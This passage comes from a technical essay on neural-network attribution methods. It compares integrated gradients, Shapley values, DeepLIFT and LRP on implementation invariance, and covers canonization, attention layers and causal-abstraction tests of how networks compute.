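Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof of completeness. The 2017 paper assumes that the function is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions, but it rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero at almost every point, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas close the gap by requiring that the function's steepness be bounded and that it have a derivative at almost every point of the path. Common deep networks meet the first requirement but can fail the second. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) has a corner wherever x₁ = x₂, so its partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and integrated gradients is undefined along that line.

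Software returns numbers anyway, and they can depend on the implementation. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ both compute the maximum. If the software uses 0 as the slope of a ReLU at zero, then all along the line it computes the gradient (0, 1) for the first network and (1, 0) for the second, and it reports these same values as the attributions. The networks are functionally equivalent, and both sets of attributions satisfy completeness. So a program that evaluates the formula on a corner may not be implementation invariant, even though the formula is invariant wherever it has a value.

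### Axioms that single out the straight line

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn collected several sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Their results cover two classes of functions. The first is analytic functions, which equal their own power series near every point. This class includes smooth networks but not those with ReLUs. The second is networks built from analytic layers and ReLUs, for which the results hold wherever integrated gradients is defined.

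| Deciding axioms | Other axioms needed | Methods compared | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | none | methods with a single monotone path | analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | all methods for functions | analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | completeness, linearity, dummy; for ReLU networks also non-decreasing positivity | all methods for functions | analytic functions and ReLU networks |
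| A rule for products of powers, with continuity | none | all methods for functions | analytic functions |

Affine scale invariance means that attributions must not depend on a feature's units. If an engineer converts a temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to keep its outputs the same, the attributions must stay the same too.

This repairs the symmetry claim. If the input is (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), and we measure x₁ in units three times as large, the input becomes (1, 1). Since the features now have equal values, symmetry forces a monotone path to move them together. In the old units this path is (3t, t), the straight line. The curved path is ruled out because its attributions depend on the units. In the product example, halving the unit of x₂ turns the input (1, 0.5) into (1, 1) and changes the attributions from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25).

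Proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. This makes sense for investors whose return depends on the total amount invested, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit it seems less natural for machine learning.

Symmetric monotonicity applies when one function is never steeper in feature i than another function is in feature j. It requires that i's attribution in the first function, divided by the change in i, not exceed j's attribution in the second, divided by the change in j. A feature that doesn't change must get zero attribution. For ReLU networks, a version of this axiom that compares slopes over short steps can replace non-decreasing positivity.

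The rule for products of powers divides the output in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2) with baseline (0, 0), x₁ gets 100/101 of the output and x₂ gets 1/101. The continuity condition extends this to other analytic functions, which are limits of sums of such products. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that if increasingly sharp SoftPlus curves replace the ReLUs, the integrated gradients approach those of the original network, as long as the straight line from the baseline to the input does not run along the original network's corners.

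### Integrated gradients and the Shapley value

The Shapley value, the basis of the popular attribution method SHAP, also comes from cost-sharing. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is switched from baseline to input, averaged over all orders of switching the features one at a time. Each order gives a path along the edges of a box, so with n features the Shapley value is an average of n! path methods. It satisfies implementation invariance, completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry.

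Sundararajan and colleagues compared the Shapley value with integrated gradients on the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller number, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the integrated gradients are 1 and 0. For the Shapley value, switching x₁ from its baseline value to its input value first leaves the output at 0, and switching x₂ then raises it to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order, x₁ gets all the credit, so the average is ½ each.

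The networks x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) both compute min(x₁, x₂). At the input (1, 3), the ReLU outputs 0 in the first network and 2 in the second. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both networks the attributions (1, 0), and the Shapley value gives both (½, ½). Implementation invariance therefore can't be used to choose between the two methods.

Both answers are defensible. Near (1, 3), only a change in x₁ affects the output, which supports giving x₁ all the credit. But the output would also be 0 if x₂ had stayed at its baseline, so x₂ was just as necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

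Their other objections to the Shapley value are practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and switching them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 calls to the network, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. The partly switched images may also be unlike any in the training data, which they suspect could distort the attributions.

The repaired theorems exclude the Shapley value in different ways. The Shapley value satisfies affine scale invariance, so the theorem based on symmetry excludes it only by considering just single-path methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify that restriction on the grounds that one path takes less computation. The other theorems exclude the Shapley value through their axioms. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (3, 1), where the output is 64, proportionality requires attributions of 48 and 16. Integrated gradients gives these values, while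 the Shapley value gives 45 and 19. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the Shapley value attributes half the output to each feature, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider naive.

The theorems are a reason to prefer integrated gradients only if one finds these axioms compelling. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, since economists have proved that no cost-sharing method has all the desirable properties. They think the less common axioms indicate in which contexts integrated gradients is preferable.

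### What causal integrated gradients holds fixed

A method can also depend on information about the world outside the network and still satisfy implementation invariance. *Causal Integrated Gradients* considers cases where some features cause others. In cells, for example, proteins called transcription factors regulate gene activity. If a network uses only a gene's activity, integrated gradients assigns all the attribution to the gene, although a transcription factor may be responsible for that activity.

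The method takes a causal graph of the features and, for each feature with causes in the graph, a surrogate model that predicts the feature from its causes. It still evaluates the network's gradients on the straight line, but uses the surrogates to pass some of a feature's credit back to its causes. Suppose a network outputs x₂ and ignores x₁, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1. If the graph has an arrow from x₁ to x₂ and the surrogate predicts x₂ as 0.8x₁, then x₁ gets 0.8 for its indirect effect and x₂ keeps 0.2. If the surrogate predicts 0.5x₁ instead, each feature gets 0.5.

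So one network can have three different explanations at the same input and baseline. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the proof fixes the graph and the surrogates and varies only the model. The surrogates need to match only as functions, so reprogramming one without changing its predictions makes no difference. The authors argue that fixing the graph and the surrogates adds no restriction, because the axiom compares two models under one explanation setup, and a change to the graph is supposed to change the attributions.

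The method does violate dummy, because it gives x₁ credit in a network that never uses x₁. The violation is deliberate, and it means that theorems assuming dummy do not apply to the method. The paper tests the benefit on synthetic data with a known causal model. For features with no causes of their own, the method's ranking agreed almost perfectly with the ranking by true causal effect, and integrated gradients did considerably worse. In that test, however, the method used the true causal mechanisms instead of surrogates learned from data. The paper describes the method as true to the data rather than to the model, and does not intend it for debugging a model's idiosyncrasies.

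## The case for methods that use the network's structure

The uniqueness theorems apply only to methods that depend only on the function the network computes, so they exclude propagation methods, which pass a score backwards through the network's graph. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, describe this as message passing, which depends on the network's structure by design. They attribute the prominence of these methods to their efficiency and high faithfulness, meaning that the network uses the features they highlight.

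### DeepLIFT on f and g

DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a baseline, and records how much each intermediate value changes between the two runs. It then works backwards from the output, assigning a factor to each step. At a weighted sum, the factor for each incoming value is its weight. At a nonlinear function, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in the function's output by the change in its input. To get a feature's attribution, we multiply the factors along each route from the feature to the output, add up the products, and multiply the total by the change in the feature.

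The hidden neuron for x₂ goes from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1) in both f and g, the two equivalent networks from the first section, so its ratio is 1.

| Step | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron for x₁, before its ReLU | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
| The same neuron, after its ReLU | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Ratio at this ReLU | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Value that reaches the outer ReLU | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
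| Output | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Ratio at the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Attribution to x₁ | 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 |
| Attribution to x₂ | 1 × (−1) × ½ = −0.5 | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |

These match the values in the appendix to Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 paper. Each pair adds up to 1, as completeness requires, but the two pairs differ.

The two answers differ because the bias is in a different place in each network. Gradient times change gave 3 and −1, a total of 2, which is 1 too many. In f, the outer ReLU removes the excess after the contributions of both features have been combined, so the Rescale rule halves both. In g, the hidden neuron for x₁ removes it, so only x₁'s contribution shrinks. A defender of DeepLIFT can therefore say that the answers differ for a reason, although nobody could infer the location of the bias from the pair (2, −1).

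### Why the chain rule does not help

The 2017 paper writes its explanation, that the chain rule fails for large steps, as an inequality between one ratio of changes and the product of two others. As printed, the inequality is wrong. If u affects w only through a single value v, then

Δw/Δu = Δw/Δv × Δv/Δu

for steps of any size, because Δv cancels (as long as neither Δu nor Δv is zero). And if a network has only one input feature, completeness gives that feature the whole change in output, whatever the graph looks like.

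The failure arises when the network combines two features. The partial derivative of F with respect to x₁ measures how F changes when x₁ changes and x₂ stays fixed, so it depends only on the function. The ratio ½ at the outer ReLU of f comes from changing both features at once, and it depends on h, a value that occurs only in f. The function alone does not determine the product of such ratios, so networks that compute the same function through different intermediate values can give different products.

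DeepLIFT's ratio at a ReLU is the ReLU's average slope between its baseline value and its actual value. DeepLIFT multiplies these averages, whereas integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point of the straight line and then averages the products. In f, the hidden ReLUs are on along the whole line, so both orders give the same result. In g, the value that reaches the outer ReLU first falls from 0 to −⅓ and then rises to 1, so this ReLU is off for half of the line. DeepLIFT uses only the endpoint values, 0 and 1, and therefore gives this ReLU a slope of 1.

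Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, rewrote the Rescale rule and a common version of LRP as backpropagation with a modified slope at each nonlinear function. They found that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well, especially on simple models, but diverges from it on recurrent networks that multiply intermediate values together. Where the approximation is good, DeepLIFT can violate the axiom only slightly, because if its attributions are within some small distance of integrated gradients for each of two equivalent networks, the attributions for the two networks differ by at most twice that distance. DeepLIFT also needs only one backward pass, far fewer than integrated gradients.

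### LRP and the bias

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs the network only on the input. It starts with a quantity called relevance, equal to the output, and at each neuron divides the relevance among the incoming values in proportion to what they contributed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the basic version, the z-rule, as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

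Here xᵢ is an incoming value and wᵢⱼ is its weight into neuron j. The z-rule is unstable when the contributions nearly cancel, so the ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. *HiLRP* (2026), a version of the method for vision transformers, proves that the z-rule conserves relevance in layers without a bias. The shares at each neuron add up to 1, so exchanging the order of the sums shows that the total is the same before and after. With biases and stabilising constants, relevance is conserved only up to those terms.

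For f and g, the result depends on how we treat the bias. Suppose first that we omit it from the denominator, as the formula above does. The output neuron of f receives 3 from x₁'s neuron and −1 from x₂'s, which add up to 2, so the output of 1 splits into 1.5 and −0.5. The output neuron of g receives 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so the split is 2 and −1. Each hidden neuron has a single input, which receives all of its relevance, so the attributions are (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. These are the LRP values in the 2017 appendix, and they equal DeepLIFT's.

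Now suppose we count the bias as one more contribution. In f, the contributions to the output neuron are 3, −1 and a bias of −1, which sum to 1, so x₁ gets 3, x₂ gets −1 and the bias gets −1. In g, the hidden neuron for x₁ has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 from x₁ and −1 from the bias, so x₁ gets 3 and the bias gets −1. x₂ still gets −1. Both networks now give the inputs the attributions (3, −1), so this example no longer violates implementation invariance.

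LRP's z-rule divides by the sum a ReLU receives. When the ReLU is on, its output equals that sum, so the two cancel. Across the whole network, the z-rule then reduces to each feature's value times its gradient, which is implementation invariant. But it has the weaknesses of plain gradients. A feature gets zero attribution where the function is flat, and in the example the two attributions add up to 2 instead of 1. So in these ReLU examples, LRP breaks implementation invariance only when it distributes the bias's contribution among the features.

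*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes LRP as implementation invariant only for standard rules on particular families of architectures. Other rules can break the axiom. The γ-rule, for instance, gives extra weight to positive contributions by adding γ times the positive part of each weight to that weight. The user chooses γ. With γ = 1 and the bias left out, the attributions are (1.2, −0.2) for f and (1.33, −0.33) for g. As γ grows, both approach (1, 0). The two networks agree in the limit, but x₂ then gets no attribution, even though raising it at (3, 1) lowers the output.

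Two older propagation methods, deconvolution and guided back-propagation, have the same fault. They stop negative signals at every ReLU, so x₂ gets zero attribution in f on every input, as Sundararajan and colleagues show. But when x₁ is fixed above 1, the output falls steadily as x₂ rises from 0 to x₁ − 1.

Discarding negative contributions can also give credit to a feature that has no effect. Suppose one neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₂, and the output is the first minus the second, which is x₁. At (3, 1) the output is 3. If only positive contributions count, the first neuron gets all 3 and passes 2.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂. The same rule would give x₂ nothing in a network that copied x₁ to the output.

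### Noise and jumps

Defenders of these methods have a good argument against plain gradients, because a ReLU network's gradient jumps at the boundaries between its linear regions, and two almost identical images can therefore have very different gradient maps. For this reason, comparisons of structure-based and gradient-based methods often test for continuity (small changes in the input should change the explanation only slightly) as well as conservation and implementation invariance.

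Both f and g have a corner at (2, 1). At (1.99, 1) the output is 0 and every method in the table gives (0, 0). At (2.01, 1) the output is 0.01, and the attributions are as follows.

| Method | f at (2.01, 1) | g at (2.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times change | (2.01, −1) | (2.01, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.020, −0.010) | (0.020, −0.010) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (0.020, −0.010) | (1.01, −1) |
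| LRP, z-rule without the bias | (0.020, −0.010) | (1.01, −1) |
| LRP, γ-rule with γ = 1, without the bias | (0.013, −0.003) | (0.020, −0.010) |

On f, the propagation methods are as smooth as integrated gradients. On g, DeepLIFT and the z-rule jump almost as much as the gradient, because two large contributions nearly cancel at the output neuron. The γ-rule prevents the jump by making the positive contribution larger than the negative one. So propagation can be much less noisy than plain gradients, but the improvement depends on the rule and on how the network computes its function.

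Users also have to choose the rules. Pahde and colleagues divided the layers of VGG-13, an image network, into four groups and tried six values of γ for each, with and without rewriting the network first, for a total of 2,592 configurations. High values in the early layers gave less noisy maps and scored well on every measure. For the other layers, the best setting depended on the measure (faithfulness, localisation or complexity), and the best configuration for each measure gave a visibly different heat map.

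### Rewriting the network first

Pahde and colleagues agree that implementation invariance is desirable. They cite Grégoire Montavon, who computed relevance scores for two implementations of the same function and got very different results. They still use propagation, but they first rewrite the network into a standard form, a step called canonization.

The usual target is batch normalisation, an operation that makes training more stable. For a single value u, it computes

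BN(u) = w × (u − μ)/√(σ + ε) + b

where μ and σ are the mean and variance recorded during training, w and b are learned, and ε is a small constant. After training, all of these are fixed, so batch normalisation is just a multiplication and an addition. If it follows a linear layer with weights w_L and bias b_L, the two operations merge into one linear layer:

w_new = w/√(σ + ε) × w_L

b_new = w/√(σ + ε) × (b_L − μ) + b

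Merging a linear layer with the batch normalisation that follows it can improve an LRP explanation. Let the linear layer compute u = x₁ − x₂, and let batch normalisation have μ = 4, w = −1, b = 0 and √(σ + ε) = 1. At (3, 1), u is 2 and the output is −(2 − 4) = 2. Suppose LRP passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged and then counts only positive contributions, leaving out the bias. In the original network, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0. The merged layer computes −x₁ + x₂ + 4, so only x₂ contributes positively, and it gets 2 while x₁ gets 0. The merged layer gives the better explanation because raising x₁ lowers the output.

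DenseNets, in which each block receives the outputs of many earlier blocks, are harder to rewrite because they have a ReLU between the normalisation and the next linear layer. Pahde and colleagues first swap the normalisation and the ReLU, replacing the ReLU with one whose corner is at a different threshold, and then merge the normalisation into the linear layer.

They tested the effect on photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet. The table shows faithfulness, which they measured by blurring the most relevant regions first and recording how far the network's score fell. The first number is for the original network and the second is for the canonized one, and higher is better. Excitation Backprop is equivalent to LRP with only positive contributions, and the other two columns are presets that assign LRP rules to types of layer.

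| Network | Excitation Backprop | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-ε+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35, 0.36 | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.36, 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.29, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.33 | 0.26, 0.33 |

Canonization helped DenseNet a lot, made no difference to ResNet on this measure, and hurt one preset on EfficientNet. It also usually raised the share of relevance inside a box around the object, for example from 0.65 to 0.77 for LRP-α2β1 on VGG-16, but on EfficientNet it lowered that share for both Excitation Backprop and LRP-α2β1.

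The original and canonized networks compute the same function, so a method that satisfied implementation invariance would score the same on both. The score differences on DenseNet therefore show that the violation can be large in a real image classifier, not only in a network built as a counterexample.

Canonization removes only the differences that someone has written a rewriting step for. Merging linear operations leaves f and g different, because a ReLU separates the two places where the bias can be. An engineer could declare one of them the standard form and convert the other to it. Both would then get the same attributions, but the engineer's choice of form would determine whether these were (1.5, −0.5) or (2, −1).

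Some differences between networks that compute the same function can be handled without rewriting the networks. Rescaling a hidden neuron, the easy case in the argument for implementation invariance, leaves every contribution in the z-rule and every product of ratios in DeepLIFT unchanged, so it doesn't affect either method's attributions.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pose a new problem because they multiply intermediate values by each other. An attention layer computes three sets of vectors from its input, called queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), and combines them like this:

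A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

A contains the attention weights, O is the output, and d is the length of a key vector. For products such as AV, a set of rules called AttnLRP assigns half the relevance to each factor. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses these rules to score input tokens, the pieces into which the model divides its input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a related version that runs as a single backward pass with modified gradients.

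*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split breaks implementation invariance. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ is 24 at (2, 3, 4). If a network computes it as (x₁x₂)x₃, the equal split gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to x₁x₂, which is then divided into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If a network computes it as x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each feature 8 in both cases.

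You et al. then tested this on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits in 14 by 14 pixel images, which it does with 85 per cent accuracy. Its attention has no softmax, so it can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) with the same weights and get the same result. They computed attributions for both versions and measured the correlation between the two sets. They also compared each method with leave-one-out, a simple method that resets one feature at a time, here by setting a pixel to zero.

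| Method | Correlation between the two versions | Correlation with leave-one-out, for each version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 and −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

The first column confirms the violation on a trained network, although the two sets of attributions are still fairly similar, at 0.79. Real transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this particular regrouping, and You and colleagues say only that standard attention may violate the axiom too. The last column is harder to interpret because they treat leave-one-out as the ground truth. It is only one way to attribute by the function, and its attributions need not add up to the output (they total 72 for the product above).

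You and colleagues also tested the methods, along with CP-LRP, on a BERT language model that they trained to classify film reviews. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values, so none passes through the softmax. On a set of short texts, its correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 for CP-LRP, 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.00 for integrated gradients. Applying CP-LRP's treatment in the middle and later layers helped most.

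The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence for methods that use the network's structure. You et al. removed words from most to least relevant according to each method, then in the reverse order, and measured how much the order affected the model's output. On the short texts the difference was 0.83 for AttnLRP, 0.79 for CP-LRP and 0.12 for integrated gradients. On the longer reviews it was 6.36, 6.75 and −0.72, so reversing the integrated gradients ranking would have improved its score. Removing words has the same drawback as blacking out pixels, and the experiment covers only one model on two tasks. Still, the LRP methods were better here at finding the words that matter to the output, even though they break the axiom and integrated gradients satisfies it.

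For a remedy, You and colleagues suggest canonizing whole attention blocks, by analogy with batch normalisation, but they have not built or tested this.

### Rules that ignore later layers

If propagation is used because the network's structure carries information, its attributions should change when the structure or the weights change in ways that matter. One test is to replace the trained weights of the later layers with random ones and compute the heat map again. *When Explanations Lie*, by Sixt and colleagues, reports that LRP, Excitation Backprop, guided back-propagation and several other propagation methods fail this test because their maps depend little on the later layers. DeepLIFT was the only propagation method tested that passed.

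Rules that keep only positive contributions are especially prone to this, because they mix the relevance a little more at every layer. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40 per cent to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two, and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it starts on the right, the split after three layers is 49.6 to 50.4. The later layers determine where the relevance starts, but the starting point has almost no effect on how the relevance is distributed at the input.

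Pahde and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They compared each heat map with the map for a random other class, using a score that is higher when the map depends less on the class. Excitation Backprop scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on three of the four networks, with or without canonization, whereas LRP-ε+ scored between 0.54 and 0.70. They caution that a high score can also mean that both maps concentrate on the same object. But a map that hardly changes with the class cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. A propagation rule can thus violate the axiom by depending on the implementation and still leave out most of what the later layers compute.

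## The case that an explanation must follow the internal computation

Propagation methods depend on how a network computes its function, but nobody can recover that computation from their attributions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms neural networks run, want explanations that describe the computation. Their objection to implementation invariance applies to every method that satisfies the axiom.

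### The argument

Take any attribution method that satisfies the axiom, and any function F.

1. The method gives the same attributions to every network that computes F.
2. Some of these networks compute F by different steps.
3. A correct account of how one network works must be wrong for a network that takes different steps.
4. So the attributions are not an account of how any of these networks works.

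The first step restates the axiom, and pairs like f and g support the second. The third step is a condition on explanations. For example, a mechanic's report that would read the same for a petrol car and an electric one can't be a description of the engine.

Defenders of the axiom can accept all four steps of the argument, since Sundararajan and colleagues do not claim to explain a network's logic. These defenders would reject a fifth step, that attributions should reveal this logic. The argument therefore shows a limit on what people can learn from attributions, and it counts against the axiom only if people need to know the steps of the network's computation.

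### Two ways to find the largest of three numbers

These two networks both return the largest of three numbers:

P(a, b, c) = max(max(a, b), c)

Q(a, b, c) = max(a, max(b, c))

P compares a with b, then compares the larger with c. Q compares b with c first. Both give the same output on every input.

At (2, 5, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), both networks output 5. The points on the straight line from the baseline are (2α, 5α, 3α). The second number is the largest at every point after the baseline, so the gradient there is (0, 1, 0). The integrated gradients are therefore (0, 5, 0) for both networks. This is a sensible way to assign credit, because the output is b. But we can't tell from it which two numbers the network compared first.

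We can't tell from the internal values at this input either. The inner maximum is max(2, 5) = 5 in P and max(5, 3) = 5 in Q. But if we set the inner maximum to 0 and run the rest of the network, P outputs max(0, 3) = 3 and Q outputs max(2, 0) = 2. The results differ because the input that enters after the inner maximum is c in P and a in Q.

### Interventions and causal abstraction

Setting an internal value by hand and observing the output is an intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use interventions to define when an algorithm correctly describes a network. They treat the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model has variables, each with a mechanism, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from other variables. Setting a value by hand replaces its mechanism with a constant.

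To compare an algorithm with a network, we give each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, and a map that converts the activity of the group into a value of the variable. The groups may not overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group. Let τ convert a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let ω convert an intervention i on the network into the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

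τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues call this version constructive abstraction. Setting the inputs also counts as an intervention, so the outputs have to match too.

Here is an example. Suppose the inputs are never negative and a network has four neurons:

r = ReLU(a − b)

p = ReLU(b)

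q = ReLU(c)

s = ReLU(r + p − q)

The network outputs s + q, which is the largest of the three inputs. The sum r + p always equals max(a, b), though no single neuron does, so we assign the pair r and p to the inner maximum of P and use their sum as its value. If we set the pair to values that add up to M, the network outputs ReLU(M − c) + c. This equals max(M, c), which P also outputs when we set its inner maximum to M, so P is a causal abstraction of this network.

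Q also predicts every output of the network, but it fails on interventions, at least with the obvious assignment. The neurons p and q carry b and c, so this assignment matches them to Q's inner maximum, with max(p, q) as its value. If we set p to 1 and q to 0 at the input (2, 5, 3), Q's inner maximum becomes 1 and Q outputs max(2, 1) = 2, but the network outputs 1. To rule out Q completely, we would have to try every other assignment.

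Even a natural description of a very small network can fail this test. Geiger and colleagues give a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers by halving the sum of three neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). They simplify it to an algorithm that checks which number is larger and copies that number, and present this as a constructive abstraction. At (2, 5) the neurons hold 0, 3 and 7, and the output is 5. Setting the first two neurons to 3 and 0, the values they would have at (5, 2), reverses the check, so the algorithm copies x₁ and outputs 2. But the network halves 3 + 0 + 7 and outputs 5 again. By their own definition, then, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network. The network adds the difference between the numbers to their sum and halves the result, without ever selecting a number.

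According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), having a particular causal structure means satisfying certain statements about what would happen under interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a theory of computation on this idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They hold that a system implements a computation if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after we redescribe the system using other variables. For them, explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

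One example is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate checks whether the first two inputs are equal, another checks whether the last two are equal, and a third checks whether those two results are equal. Psychologists use a version of this task with shapes to test whether children and animals can recognise a relation between relations. A second circuit could compare the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then check whether those two results are equal. It would always give the same output as the first circuit, because both output 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even. But none of its gates compares the first two inputs, so it would be wrong to explain its output by saying that it detected a match between them.

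### The order of addition in a trained network

To test a hypothesis about a trained network, researchers have to decide which internal values to insert. A common choice is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input but replaces some internal values with those from a run on another input. The inserted values are therefore ones the network produces itself.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network computes x + y first and then adds z. They run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the internal value thought to represent x + y with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

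However, this pair of inputs can't distinguish the possible orders of addition. If the network added y and z first, the corresponding swap would give 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, and adding x and z first would also give 12. With (4, 6, 9) as the second input, the result would be 13 if the network added x and y first, 16 for y and z, and 15 for x and z. This is why the definition requires a match for every pair of inputs.

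Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They first trained it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Because many neurons may jointly encode a sum, they used an optimiser to search each layer for a set of 256 directions in the space of neuron activity that could encode it. They measured the share of interchange interventions in which the network's output matched the algorithm's.

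Up to layer 4, the researchers could locate each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not added anything yet. At layer 11, they could locate only the total. In between, the hypothesis that the network adds x and y first matched more interventions than the hypotheses for the other two orders. They think this is because the network processes the numbers from left to right and has no access to z while it processes y. Even this hypothesis was only partly accurate. They conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, and propose describing it with a combined algorithm that switches between simpler ones.

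One hypothesis, that the network computes the total with no intermediate sum, did pass every test at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial and describe a trade-off, since a hypothesis with more internal structure has more ways to be wrong. An explanation based on the function alone is at the safe end of this trade-off. For the function x + y + z with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes to each number its own value. These attributions are correct whatever the order of addition, so they provide no evidence about the order.

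Geiger and colleagues (2021) also applied the method to a harder task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both sentences contain words like "every", "no" and "not". A tree-shaped algorithm that works up from words to phrases solves this task. A BERT language model reached 88 per cent accuracy on it, and an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46 per cent. Interchange interventions showed that BERT partly implements the algorithm and the LSTM does not. This is evidence that the method works on trained networks, but because the two models differ in their outputs, it has no direct bearing on networks with equal outputs.

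### Does equal behaviour mean equal reasoning?

Geiger and colleagues made this objection explicitly in 2023, but against LIME and similar methods, not integrated gradients. LIME fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to a network's outputs near one input and presents that model as the explanation. They note that LIME gives the same explanations for models with identical behaviour but different internal structure, and that people advertise this as a benefit. In their view, such methods "do not tell us anything meaningful about the abstract causal structure" between input and output.

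Sundararajan and colleagues call the same property of LIME appealing, because it means LIME satisfies implementation invariance. They criticise LIME for other reasons, including that the function may be flat everywhere near the input.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Geiger and colleagues accept that gradient-based attributions measure causal properties if they satisfy some basic axioms. They define behaviour as the function from inputs to outputs, and represent it as a causal model with just two variables, an input and an output. P and Q share this model. Attributions can therefore be causal explanations, but of a model that leaves out everything between input and output.

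*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) surveys how researchers test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately represents the model's reasoning. It identifies three assumptions behind these tests, including the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this is true, networks with equal outputs never reason differently, so premise 2 of the argument against the axiom is false and the conflict is removed.

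The assumption correctly implies that models that reason in the same way make the same predictions. It also implies that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, which is false for P and Q if the order of the comparisons is part of their reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the assumption that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. This test is close to implementation invariance, but it is a requirement on accounts of a model's reasoning. It depends on the half of the assumption that P and Q violate, namely that models making the same decisions reason in the same way. Without that half, different explanations for the two models may both be correct.

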